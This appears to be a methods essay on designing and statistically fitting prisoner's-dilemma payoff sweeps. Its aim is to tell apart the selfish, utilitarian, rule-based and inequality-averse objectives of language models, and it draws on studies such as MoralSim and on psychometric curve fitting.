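| Selfish | Defects above T = 3 | Always defects | Always defects |
| Utilitarian | Defects above T = 6 | Always defects | Always cooperates |
| Strict | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Threshold | Defects above T = 106 | Defects above λ = 50 | Always cooperates |
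| Fixed-penalty | Defects above T = 103 | Defects above λ = 20 | Defects above λ = 100 |

The last column matters most. At T = 4 and λ = 200, the fixed-penalty agent defects to get 800 points instead of 600, and the other player gets nothing instead of 600. The pair loses 400 points, so the breach prevents no disaster. The agent defects because its private gain of 200 now exceeds the penalty of 100. A driver who parks illegally whenever the errand is worth more than the fine treats parking rules the same way.

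Raising T alone could easily hide this difference. With ξ = 103, the fixed-penalty agent switches at T = 106, as the threshold agent does. Someone who saw only that sweep might conclude that the model had learned a rule that allows exceptions to prevent catastrophe, when it had learned a rule that it would break for enough points.

### A threshold or a charge for each breach

A utilitarian might subtract a constant penalty c from joint welfare each time it breaks the rule. It would then defect on a cooperator when T + S − c is more than 2R, which is the threshold agent's condition with c in place of τ. If c equals τ, the two agents make the same choice in every game with one rule that can be broken only once, so no sweep of T, R, S or λ in those games can separate them.

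Critics have long worried that threshold deontology collapses into consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one that rises with the wrongness of the act, so that stepping on a baby needs far more justification than stepping on a snail. Citing Amartya Sen, it suggests that the sliding version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own actions.

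A choice that breaks the rule several times at once can distinguish an agent with a fixed threshold from one that subtracts a penalty for each breach. Suppose four players have each cooperated, and the second mover must give all four the same reply. With T = 36, R = 3 and S = 0, defecting adds 30 points to joint welfare in each game and 120 in all. An agent that defects when the total gain exceeds 100 would defect. An agent that subtracts 100 for each breach would subtract 400 from the gain of 120, so it would cooperate. If the four games came one at a time and each agent judged them separately, both would cooperate in all four.

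This works only if the threshold applies to the total. Cook quotes a case from Alexander in which the threshold for torture is 100 lives and the police torture two innocent siblings of a terrorist to save 100 hostages. Alexander thinks the threshold deontologist must condemn this, because 100 lives justify torturing one person but not two. An agent that needed another 100 points for each further breach would behave like the agent that subtracts a charge for each breach, so the four-player test would not distinguish them.

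How an agent counts breaches of a rule can matter as much as how it weighs them. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, imagines a prison worker with two dials. The first increases prisoner A's pain and reduces prisoner B's by twice as much, and the second increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much. Turning either dial alone harms one prisoner to help the other, which a deontologist would normally forbid, but turning both leaves each prisoner better off. Huemer argues that calling the behaviour one action or two cannot change whether it is permissible.

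A points version could give one player −60 and the other +120 for the first action, and the reverse for the second. Each action adds 60 points to joint welfare, so the pair adds 120. An agent that requires a total gain of at least 100 refuses either action alone but accepts both together. An agent that applies a 100-point penalty to each action refuses them both alone and as a pair, since the pair's gain of 120 is less than its penalty of 200. An agent that sees the pair as one act that harms nobody accepts it at any scale, so the experimenter also needs to try smaller payoffs to distinguish this agent from the one with the threshold.

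Another test lets the agent change the stakes before it chooses. In a second case of Alexander's, the police have 99 hostages to save, one short of the threshold for torture, and lure a man in a wheelchair towards the bomb so that torture becomes permissible and everyone can be saved. Cook replies that luring him would itself be wrong. In a game where T is 104, R is 3 and S is 0, mutual cooperation gives the pair 6 points, 98 fewer than if one player defects, so a threshold agent cooperates. If it could first lower R to 1, the difference would grow to 102, and its rule would let it defect and get the pair 104. A threshold agent that maximised joint welfare wherever its rule allowed would therefore have reason to make the cooperative outcome worse. An agent that subtracts a fixed charge of 100 for defecting would not, because defecting is worth only 4 to it after the charge and it can already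 get 6 by cooperating.

### What a hundred points could mean

Unlike a threshold of fifty lives, a threshold of 100 points is ambiguous unless the prompt includes the value of a point. Multiplying every payoff by 50 could mean that the stakes are fifty times higher, or only that the experimenter has changed the unit, as when a shop lists its prices in cents instead of dollars. An agent that took it as a change of unit would have no reason to break its rule at λ = 50, even if it had a real threshold. Stating that each point is worth a dollar at every scale would rule out that reading.

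The threshold might also be a ratio. Cook reads Nagel's fifty lives as giving the rule against killing about fifty times the weight of the consequences. One way to apply this to the game is to have the agent defect only when its gain, T − R, is more than fifty times the cooperator's loss, R − S. With R = 3 and S = 0, it would switch at T = 153. This is a sliding threshold, with τ equal to 49 times the cooperator's loss. Scaling multiplies the gain and the loss by the same factor, so it would never change this agent's choice. If a scaling sweep doesn't change an agent's choice, that is therefore evidence against a fixed threshold but not against a sliding one, and only a long sweep of T could distinguish a sliding threshold from a strict rule.

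Ellis's point about currency also applies to τ, because writing τ in points assumes that the agent trades the wrongness of a breach against points at some rate. The agent's choices can reveal such a rate whether or not anything justifies it, but the rate may hold only for this rule. Cook expects that extending the fifty-to-one ratio to other rules would get very complicated, and a τ measured for defecting on cooperators is weak evidence of how many points would make the same model lie.

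The prisoner's dilemma is also an odd test for the kind of threshold Moore had in mind. Alexander notes that the case for breaking a rule is stronger when doing so averts something horrible than when it merely makes people quite well off. In the game, the extra points are a gain for the player who breaks the rule. A model that would break a promise to save a city could refuse to exploit a cooperator for a million points without being inconsistent.

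## Designing a sweep that separates the objectives

A useful sweep needs games in which the candidate objectives lead to different predictions, and it should give the model as few other reasons as possible to change its choice.

### Who moves, and how often

Second movers suit a sweep better than simultaneous players because they know the other player's move before they choose. Simultaneous players have to guess, and people with different objectives can also hold different beliefs about each other. In the experiment by Miettinen and colleagues, students who cooperated only with cooperators expected 67 per cent of second movers to answer cooperation with cooperation, while students who always defected expected 35 per cent. The true figure was 47 per cent. A simultaneous sweep would mix the effects of these beliefs with the effects of the players' objectives.

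Baader, Gächter and colleagues ran a second-mover sweep with people in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022). They first gave 249 people eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas each, with no feedback between games. More than 70 per cent changed their second-mover strategy at least once, so a label such as "conditional cooperator" often fits a person in one game but not in another. In a follow-up, 97 second movers each faced 64 games.

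One round is also better than many, because repetition gives a selfish agent reasons to cooperate and adds a record of past play to the prompt. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of 21 open-weight models play each other for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. The models came from seven families, each at three stages: pretrained only, then fine-tuned on example answers, then trained further on preferences or rewards. Showing the last forty rounds instead of the last two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points at the second stage and 11 at the third, compared with about 1 for the pretrained models. In one of the games, a public goods game where players choose whether to contribute to a shared pool, halving the return on contributions lowered cooperation by about 10 points at both later stages. The length of the visible history can therefore affect cooperation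 about as much as a large change in payoffs.

### Varying the gain and the loss separately

Once the other player has cooperated, the objectives discussed so far depend on at most two quantities: the second mover's gain from defecting, T − R, and the cooperator's loss, R − S.

| Second mover | Defects on a cooperator when |
|---|---|
| Selfish | The gain is above 0 |
| Utilitarian | The gain is above the loss |
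| Fixed-penalty | The gain is above ξ |
| Threshold-deontological | The gain minus the loss is above τ |
| Strict deontological | Never |

With R = 3 and S = 0, the cooperator's loss is 3 at every T. A utilitarian and a fixed-penalty agent with ξ = 3 both defect once the gain from defecting exceeds 3. Both switch at T = 6, so a temptation sweep cannot distinguish them, however fine its steps.

The same problem arises for values of ξ other than 3. Whenever a model switches above T = R, some value of ξ and some weight on the other player's points each predict the switch exactly. For example, a switch at T = 4.5 fits both a penalty of 1.5 and a weight of one half. Sweeping a single payoff yields only one number, the switching point, which isn't enough to choose between explanations that each have an adjustable parameter.

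The two agents come apart if the gain stays fixed while the loss changes. At T = 4 the gain is 1. Raising S from 0 reduces the cooperator's loss, which falls to 1 at S = 2. Beyond that point defecting adds to joint welfare, so the utilitarian defects. The fixed-penalty agent still gains only 1 point, less than its penalty of 3, and cooperates at every S. (S passes P along the way if P is 1, so the table stops being a prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't affect a second mover who has seen cooperation, but setting P at 2.5 would preserve the usual ordering for longer.)

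Multiplying all the payoffs by λ at T = 4 has the opposite effect. The gain becomes λ and the loss 3λ, so the utilitarian cooperates at every scale, while the fixed-penalty agent defects once λ exceeds 3. A third option is to repeat the temptation sweep with a different R. At R = 5 and S = 0, the utilitarian switches at T = 10 and the fixed-penalty agent at T = 8.

The sweep of S gives the most direct evidence of concern for the other player, because it changes nothing the second mover can earn. But it may need more data than a sweep of T. In the 64 games of Baader and colleagues, the gain affected cooperation almost four times as strongly as the loss did, with both measured as a share of R.

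A model might also combine a weight on the other player's payoff with a fixed reluctance to defect. Baader and colleagues allowed for this by estimating, for each person, both a weight and a bias towards or against cooperation that didn't depend on the payoffs. In their simulations, leaving out an existing bias severely distorted the estimated weight. The weight and the bias can be estimated together if both T and S vary.

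P is a useful check because it shouldn't affect the choices of any of these second movers. If a model's choice changes with P, the model may be rewarding the other player for giving up a safe payoff, or it may have misread the table. Baader and colleagues could test this for 68 people and found that the weight on the other player varied significantly with P for only four.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) combined two of these changes in a different experiment, in which models were told how similar the other player was to them. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Raising the benefit to the other player, at the same cost to the cooperator, led models to start cooperating at lower levels of similarity. A fixed-penalty agent should instead have responded to the scale and ignored the benefit. But a selfish player might also cooperate with a near-copy, expecting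 the copy to do the same, so the result is only weak evidence of concern for the other player.

### An agent that dislikes being ahead

A dislike of inequality can look exactly like a concern for joint welfare. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, an agent values its own payoff minus a penalty for the gap between the two players' payoffs. The penalty is β times the gap when the agent is ahead and γ times the gap when it is behind. The review *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) gives the usual limits as 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ γ. If β were 1 or more, an agent that was ahead would no longer want a higher payoff for itself.

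When β is one half and the agent is ahead, its value for an outcome is

own − ½(own − other) = ½(own + other).

This is half the joint total, so the agent that dislikes being ahead ranks these outcomes as a utilitarian does. A second mover who has seen cooperation ends up with R against R or T against S, so it is never behind as long as T is at least S. The agent switches at T = 6 in the temptation sweep and at S = 2 in the sweep of S, and scaling the payoffs doesn't change its choices, so it would look like a utilitarian in all three sweeps.

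Measured values of β are close enough to one half for this to matter. Baader and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.41 for 70 second movers. They didn't need to distinguish aversion to being ahead from general concern for the other player, because the second mover earned at least as much as the first in all 64 games. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated a β of about 0.54 and a γ of about 0.45 for Google's Gemma from its play in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. With R = 3 and S = 0, an agent with that β would switch at T = 3/(1 − 0.54), or about 6.5. In a sweep in whole points, it would cooperate at 6 and defect at 7, as a utilitarian might.

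Some games therefore have to give the model less than the other player. A designer can do this by paying the first mover a bonus regardless of what the second mover does. Starting from T = 4, R = 3 and S = 0, a bonus of 7 means that cooperating gives the model 3 and the first mover 10, while defecting gives them 4 and 7. The joint totals are 13 and 11, so the utilitarian still cooperates. The inequality-averse agent defects, because that earns it one more point and narrows the gap from 7 to 3.

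Varying the bonus b also measures γ. When b is small, cooperating leaves the agent b points behind and is worth 3 − γb. Defecting leaves it 4 − b points ahead and is worth 4 − ½(4 − b), or 2 + b/2. The two are equal at b = 1/(γ + ½), which is 2 if the agent doesn't mind being behind (γ = 0) and 1 if γ is also ½, as in the table.

| Second mover | Raising T | Raising S at T = 4 | Scaling at T = 4 | Raising the bonus at T = 4 |
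|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Defects above 6 | Defects above 2 | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Fixed-penalty, ξ = 3 | Defects above 6 | Always cooperates | Defects above λ = 3 | Always cooperates |
| Inequality-averse, β = ½ | Defects above 6 | Defects above 2 | Always cooperates | Defects above 1 |
| Strict deontological | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates | Always cooperates |

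The second mover also ends up behind if it cooperates after the other player has defected. But a model that defects in that case may be retaliating. The bonus avoids this problem because the other player has still cooperated. Being ahead or behind makes a large difference to how people treat others. Kerschbamer found that about 95 per cent of participants were at least as kind when ahead as when behind. In the study by Baader and colleagues, first movers, who could never be ahead, gave the other player's payoff an average weight of −0.11.

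### The two roles of S

In a symmetric table, S is the payoff to whichever player cooperates while the other defects. When the agent moves second, only the other player's S matters after cooperation, and only its own S matters after defection. In simultaneous play both matter, and they have opposite effects on a utilitarian's choice, because raising the agent's own S makes cooperating better for the pair and raising the other player's S makes defecting better.

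An asymmetric table, which gives the players different payoffs, can change one player's S without changing the other's. For example, a utilitarian in simultaneous play might think the other player will cooperate with probability 0.75, with T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1. When S = 0 for both players, it expects cooperating to yield 2 more joint points than defecting. Each point added to the other player's S reduces this advantage by 0.75, so the utilitarian switches to defecting when that S reaches about 2.7. Each point added to its own S raises the advantage by 0.25. If both change together, the advantage falls by 0.5 per point and the switch comes at S = 4. A symmetric sweep that stopped at R would therefore find no switch.

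Changing the other player's payoffs also changes that player's incentives, so a model may revise its belief about what that player will do. An allocation table avoids this problem because only the model chooses. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) used such tables, in which the model picks "Left" or "Right" and each option fixes both players' payoffs. Models generally chose the highest total payoff when told to care about efficiency, the smallest difference between payoffs when told to dislike inequality, and the largest payoff for themselves when told to be self-interested. There were a few exceptions, such as Llama-3-70B failing to choose the more equal option in one game. Even so, such tables can clearly distinguish these aims when a prompt supplies them. They can't test for a rule against betraying cooperators, because the other player has had no chance to cooperate.

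### Giving a rule-follower a rule

The strict agent in the table above always cooperates because it treats the game as one its rule covers. A neutral matrix with options A and B contains no promise to break and nobody to deceive. A model with a firm rule against breaking agreements might therefore treat it as an arithmetic problem and maximise its own points, which would make it look selfish.

Kerschbamer recommends a neutral frame for measuring how people value others' earnings, because a code of conduct or a preference for honesty could otherwise affect the choice. An experimenter testing for rules wants to find those influences, and should therefore run the same sweep in both a neutral frame and one that states a rule.

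*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) used a test called MoralSim to compare how nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, played neutral and moral versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game. Each game had one neutral version and three moral ones. In the moral versions, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies could train on data that violated users' privacy, or rival makers of a household cleaner could use a harmful formula. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the settings a low payoff meant bankruptcy. Backmann and colleagues ran each of the 32 combinations five times per model, without telling the models what to aim for.

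All nine models cooperated more in the moral contexts. Averaged over both games, GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 34.0 to 55.8, and Qwen-3's from 0 to 7.9. The table gives cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who always cooperated, with no risk of bankruptcy.

| Model | Neutral | Privacy | Cleaner | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
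| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 62% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o might well have looked selfish in a neutral sweep, and could have looked like an agent that kept its word in a sweep with a contract. The individual figures are rough. Judging by the reported spread, the 40 per cent for GPT-4o comes from two runs in which it always cooperated and three in which it never did.

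In a MoralSim market with 88 customers, each company gets 44 if both behave well. If only one cheats, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. The total is 88 either way, so T + S equals 2R, and a utilitarian who counts only the two players is indifferent between cooperating with a cooperator and cheating. The models behaved differently in the moral contexts, but not necessarily because they were following a rule. In the privacy and environmental contexts, a utilitarian who also counted the users or the environment would have cooperated too. The contract context is a better test because cheating harms only the partner. Even there, Backmann and colleagues suggest that models may have cooperated more because the players were partners instead of competitors.

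DeepSeek-R1 never cheated a cooperating partner under the contract in the public goods game, where it had to name the amount it would report, but almost always did in the prisoner's dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing "report zero earnings" as an option may make it seem legitimate. Any payoff table also lists the breach as an option, so a sweep may understate how firmly a model keeps a rule elsewhere. The risk of bankruptcy also had a large effect in some cases, reducing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation with a cooperating partner in the privacy context from 100 per cent to 1.7 per cent. A sweep should leave out cut-offs such as bankruptcy, because they change what a point is worth.

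To add a rule to a sweep, the prompt could state that both players have signed an agreement to choose a particular option and that the choice affects nobody else. The points should be the same as in the neutral version.

### How far to go, and in what steps

The sweep should start with payoffs at which even a selfish agent would cooperate. Baader and colleagues included 16 games with T below R, and second movers cooperated 97 per cent of the time. At the highest T, twice R, they cooperated 20 per cent of the time. Another 15 games had T + S above 2R, so a utilitarian should defect in them. With both kinds of game, a person could not maximise their own earnings by always defecting, or the joint total by always cooperating. The same mixture prevents a model that always makes the same choice from appearing to pursue either objective.

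The upper end is harder to choose because a threshold can be arbitrarily high. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026) that models such as GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, so such a model's choices may not change over a short sweep. If each step multiplies the gain by a constant factor, a sweep from 1 to 1,000 points needs only a few more steps than a short one.

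Equal steps are inefficient over such a range. Locating a switch near a gain of 1 to within 5 per cent would take steps of 0.05 points, or about 20,000 values. If each value is instead 5 per cent larger than the last, about 140 are enough. A binary search over those 140 values needs to test only eight of them, provided that the model answers consistently and switches once.

Each halving tests the geometric mean of the current limits (the square root of their product). For a range from 1 to 1,000, that is about 32. If the model defects there, the switch lies between 1 and 32, and the next value to test is 5.6. A model that switches at a gain of 3 would face gains of about 32, 5.6, 2.4, 3.7, 2.9, 3.3, 3.1 and 3.0. These eight answers narrow the switch to between 2.94 and 3.02, a range of less than 3 per cent, whereas seven would leave a range of about 5.5 per cent.

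One stray answer would permanently send this search into the wrong half, and the search could miss a model that switched back at higher stakes. It is safer to start with a coarse grid over the whole range, doubling the gain at each step from 1 to 1,024, and then to halve only the intervals where the choice changes. Liu and colleagues used four values of the main payoff in each game and fitted a straight line, which was enough to show that cooperation tended to fall as incentives worsened, but not to find where a particular model's choice flipped.

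The grid should avoid values at which both options score equally under a candidate objective, such as T = 6 for the utilitarian one, because either answer would fit that objective. Baader and colleagues also used only positive multiples of ten, to avoid zeros and awkward numbers. An experimenter can get such numbers by choosing a larger unit at the start and keeping it throughout.

### Checking what the model has read

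A switching point means little if the model has misread each player's payoff. Baader and colleagues asked online participants eight questions about the payoffs before every game. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports a similar check on language models, which had to work out how much money each player would receive. For a sweep, the questions should cover both players' points under each option and which option has the larger total. They belong in a separate session, because asking a model to add up the points just before it chooses may make the total more likely to affect its choice.

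The prompt also has to list both players' points without setting the model a goal. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gave the actions neutral names, Blue and Yellow, but it listed only the model's own points and set the goal of maximising them over 100 rounds. Although that may be reasonable for comparing models with human players, a model that followed those instructions would look selfish whatever objective it had learned in training.

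A sweep needs to swap both which label means "cooperate" and which option comes first. Baader and colleagues randomised the labels A and B and found no significant effect on people, but models can be more sensitive to order. In MoralSim's prisoner's dilemma prompts with a moral context, the moral choice was always Option 1, so a preference for the first option would have been scored as moral behaviour.

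Finally, an objective inferred from one set of games should predict choices in others. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) gives the example of a prompt telling a model to offer a random amount between $6 and $9, which could reproduce how people share $20 but would make no sense for sharing $5. To test their own simulated players, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and compared the predictions with what people did. Drawing at random from a set fixed in advance prevents experimenters from choosing games that suit a favoured explanation.

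### A short protocol

1. Write down what each candidate objective predicts for every game, including the fixed-penalty and inequality-averse look-alikes.
2. Ask the comprehension questions in separate sessions, and set aside any table the model misreads.
3. Begin with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and tell the model that the other player has cooperated. Changing one thing at a time, set T to 2 and then to values that give gains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Set S to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5, the scale λ to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024, and the other player's bonus to 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7. Counting the starting game once, this makes 30 tables.
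4. Present each table with both assignments of labels and both orders, first in neutral terms and then under a signed agreement. This takes 240 prompts, each in a fresh session, before any repeats.
5. Wherever the choice changes between neighbouring values, narrow the interval by halving.
6. Use the best-fitting objective to predict choices in games drawn at random from a set fixed beforehand, including some with a different structure, such as allocation tables.

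## Estimating the switching point from noisy answers

The switching points derived so far are for agents that always pick the option they value more. A language model given the same prompt 40 times often gives a mixture of answers, which may be close to even near the switching point. An experimenter therefore has to estimate the switching point from the share of defections at each payoff.

### Why repeated answers form a curve

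A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a score to every possible next token and draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Buchanan and Foster show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) that, for one-token answers such as "A" or "B", this process is exactly the logit model economists use to describe choices. The log of the odds of A over B is A's score minus B's, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the model picks A 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 per cent of the time at 0.5.

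If the score for defecting rises gradually with T, the share of defections does too. How steeply the share rises depends partly on the sampling temperature. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) had a model guess which of two boxes a ball came from, and its guesses became more random as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found that GPT-4o chose the gamble with the highest expected utility less often at higher temperatures. The temperature should therefore stay the same throughout a sweep.

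At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 40 repeats provide little more information than one. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) still fitted a logit model to such answers, but its noise term represents differences between dilemmas instead of between repeats. A model that reasons before answering makes many random draws before it reaches "A" or "B", so the logit curve is only an approximation for such a model.

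### The curve and its four parameters

A convenient curve for a temptation sweep is a logistic function of the logarithm of T, with room for stray answers at both ends:

P(defect) = ε₁ + (1 − ε₁ − ε₂) / (1 + (T*/T)^k).

The logarithm suits a grid in which each value is a constant multiple of the last.

The switching point, T*, is the value of T at which the part of the curve that depends on payoffs is halfway up. It is the only parameter that we can compare directly with the predictions for each objective. Lapses can make the share of defections at T* differ from 50 per cent. For example, if 20 per cent of answers at high T were cooperative lapses and there were no lapses at low T, the share at T* would be 40 per cent.

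The slope, k, measures how sharply the model distinguishes payoffs near T*. Without lapses, the odds of defecting are (T/T*)^k. A steep slope shows that the model is consistent, but a consistent model could be selfish or utilitarian. In *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) prefer to report the width, which is the distance over which the curve without lapses rises from 5 to 95 per cent. The width is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the horizontal axis.

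The lapse rates are ε₁, the rate of defection that remains however low T goes, and ε₂, the rate of cooperation that remains however high T goes. Slips and misread answers contribute to both. A large ε₂ should be checked further, because a model that applied a strict rule in 30 per cent of sessions and maximised joint welfare in the rest would also produce an ε₂ of 0.3.

Lapse rates may also depend on the stakes. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) models a chooser for whom attention takes effort. In its simulations, larger incentives cut the lapse rate at the lower end from about 21 per cent to 1 per cent and made the curve steeper, while the threshold hardly moved. A change in slope or lapse rates without a change in T* is therefore weak evidence of a different objective.

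### A worked example

Suppose a second mover sees the other player cooperate, with R = 3 and S = 0, and answers 40 times at each of seven values of T. The most common way to fit a curve for the probability of defection is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If the second mover defects d times at a given T and the curve predicts a defection probability of p, that value of T adds d ln p + (40 − d) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood. A computer then searches for the parameters with the highest total.

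| T | Defections out of 40 | Defections predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 32 | 31.9 |
| 8 | 37 | 36.6 |
| 12 | 39 | 39.1 |

The best fit has T* = 5.94, k = 8.9 and lapse rates of about 2 per cent at each end. Raising T by a tenth multiplies the odds of defecting by about 2.3, and T has to nearly double, from 4.3 to 8.3, for the curve without lapses to rise from 5 to 95 per cent. (Real answers would usually scatter more widely around the curve than these invented ones.)

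The 95 per cent interval for T* runs from about 5.6 to 6.3. This is the standard approximation, based on how quickly the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values. The bootstrap, an alternative, simulates many data sets from the fitted curve, refits each one and takes the middle 95 per cent of the estimates.

| Objective | Predicted T* | What the interval implies |
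|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | Ruled out |
| Utilitarian | 6 | Fits |
| Strict deontological | None | Ruled out |
| Threshold-deontological | 6 + τ | Fits only if τ is below about 0.3 |
| Fixed-penalty | 3 + ξ | Fits if ξ is between about 2.6 and 3.3 |
| Weight α on the other's payoff | 3 + 3α | Fits if α is between about 0.87 and 1.09 |
| Averse to being ahead | 3/(1 − β) | Fits if β is between about 0.47 and 0.52 |

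The sweep clearly rules out two objectives and limits the parameters of the others.

### What goes wrong without lapse rates

Many researchers fit the curve with both lapse rates set to zero. This does little harm in the example, where T* stays at 5.94 and the slope falls from 8.9 to 7.4. The log-likelihood drops by about 1, which is too little to show that the lapse rates are needed.

The harm is greater when the sweep goes far beyond the switching point. Suppose the experimenter adds T = 100 and the model defects in 39 of 40 answers. Under the curve without lapses, each answer at T = 100 has about a one in a billion chance of being cooperative. The fit can only make the one cooperative answer less improbable by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the slope from 7.4 to 5.8. When the fit includes lapse rates, the slope stays near 9.

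Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* shows the same problem in a visual detection task with about 300 trials. A single blink at the easiest level cut the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, while a fit that allowed for lapses gave 1.062. In their simulations, with lapse rates of up to 5 per cent, ignoring lapses lowered the estimated slope by as much as 30 per cent and also biased the threshold. Adding trials made the problem worse, because the bias stayed the same size while the interval around the wrong value shrank.

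They recommend estimating the lapse rate but keeping it between 0 and 0.06, so that real disagreement is not mistaken for carelessness. That limit suits attentive human observers, but a language model may need a higher one. They also caution that the estimated lapse rate is unreliable because few lapses occur in any data set. In the worked example, each estimate of 2 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

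### When there is no single clean flip

If the model never defects in 40 answers, its true defection rate may still be above zero. A model that defected 7.2 per cent of the time would give 40 cooperative answers in a row about once in twenty tries, since 0.928 to the power of 40 is about 0.05. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual interval, based on the normal distribution, fails when all answers agree. Here it would have zero width. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and the Wilson interval here runs from 0 to 8.8 per cent.

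A flat response also bounds T*. If R = 3, S = 0 and the gain from defecting went up to 1,024, the highest T was 1,027. A model that still cooperated there almost certainly has a T* above 1,027, which rules out the utilitarian objective and any τ below 1,021. The model could still be following a strict rule, applying a higher threshold or picking one option out of habit. If the model defects at every T tested, T* is below the lowest one.

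The flip may be perfectly sharp, with the model cooperating in all 40 answers at T = 5 and defecting in all 40 at T = 7. Any sufficiently steep curve fits these counts, so k has no best value and the software may report a meaningless one. The experimenter can conclude only that T* is between 5 and 7, and can narrow that range by testing values in between.

The majority choice may change more than once during a sweep. With 40 answers at each value, a drop from 20 defections to 17 at the next value is well within chance, but a sequence such as 3, 35, 6 and 38 defections is not, and no curve that only rises can fit it. Reporting a single T* would then hide the main finding, so the report should list every interval in which the majority choice changes. Buchanan and Foster's test of continuity requires only that the preference cross indifference somewhere along a path, so a model could pass it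 with three crossings.

In a payoff sweep, the grid should extend until the share of defections levels off at both ends. Suppose the example had stopped at T = 6, where 20 of 40 answers were defections. A curve with T* = 6 and no lapses fits the first four counts well, but so does one with T* = 5.5 and an ε₂ of 0.3. Only answers at higher values of T can distinguish them. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts only errors that persist at the extremes as lapses, because mistakes at the easiest level tested may just mean that the range was too short. *ALINE* (2025), a system that chooses which measurement to take next, also picked easy, extreme levels when its task was to estimate lapse rates.

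### Fitting an objective to every choice

A separate curve for each sweep cannot combine evidence from changes in T, S and scale. The alternative is to write down what each objective values, predict every choice from it and compare the likelihoods. Let D be the advantage of defecting under a given objective. For a second mover who has seen cooperation, D is T − R for the selfish objective, T + S − 2R for the utilitarian one and T − R − ξ for the fixed penalty. A simple choice rule is

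P(defect) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−kD)),

where ε is the share of answers chosen at random and k is now the precision, which measures how closely choices follow D.

On the seven games in the example, the utilitarian objective and a fixed penalty of 3 have the same D and therefore the same likelihood. Suppose we add an eighth game by multiplying the payoffs T = 4, R = 3 and S = 0 by 8, which gives T = 32, R = 24 and S = 0, and the model defects in 2 of 40 answers to it. The table shows the log-likelihood of all 320 answers. A higher (less negative) number means a better fit.

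| Objective | Best log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −104 |
| Fixed-penalty | At most −146 |
| Selfish | At most −197 |
| Strict deontological | −220 |

The model defected in 37 of 40 answers when its gain was 5, in only 2 of 40 when the gain was 8, and in 39 of 40 when it was 9. The fixed-penalty curve can only rise with the gain, so no values of ξ, ε and k make it fit all three results. The utilitarian objective fits because at the larger scale the cooperator's loss of 24 outweighs the gain of 8. Under the strict objective, every defection would be a lapse, so 44 per cent of answers would have to be mistakes.

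The log-likelihood difference of 42 between the first two is very large, but an inequality-averse agent with β = ½ would tie with the utilitarian here. When differences are small, the comparison should penalise objectives with more adjustable parameters, for example by subtracting 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter (the Akaike criterion). The best-fitting objective may still describe the model poorly, so its predictions need checking against the counts.

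An agent's choices depend only on the ratios between its weights. Doubling the weights on both players' payoffs and halving the precision k leaves every prediction unchanged, so the experimenter has to fix either k or the scale of the weights. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fixed k at 1 in one of its models and left the scale of the weights free.

#### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

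*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) applied this approach to three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three social dilemmas of one to five rounds against scripted partners whose rules were in the prompt. The dilemmas involved contributing to a public good, preventing a collective loss, and using a shared resource that could collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of these ten times each to show how much their choices varied.

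The fitted utility function has weights for the model's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The choice rule adds parameters for precision, lapse rate, discounting of later rounds, occasional failure to plan ahead and a tendency to repeat the previous action. Abels and colleagues estimated all of these together because one action can have several explanations. A low contribution, for example, could come from indifference to the partner or from failing to think about later rounds.

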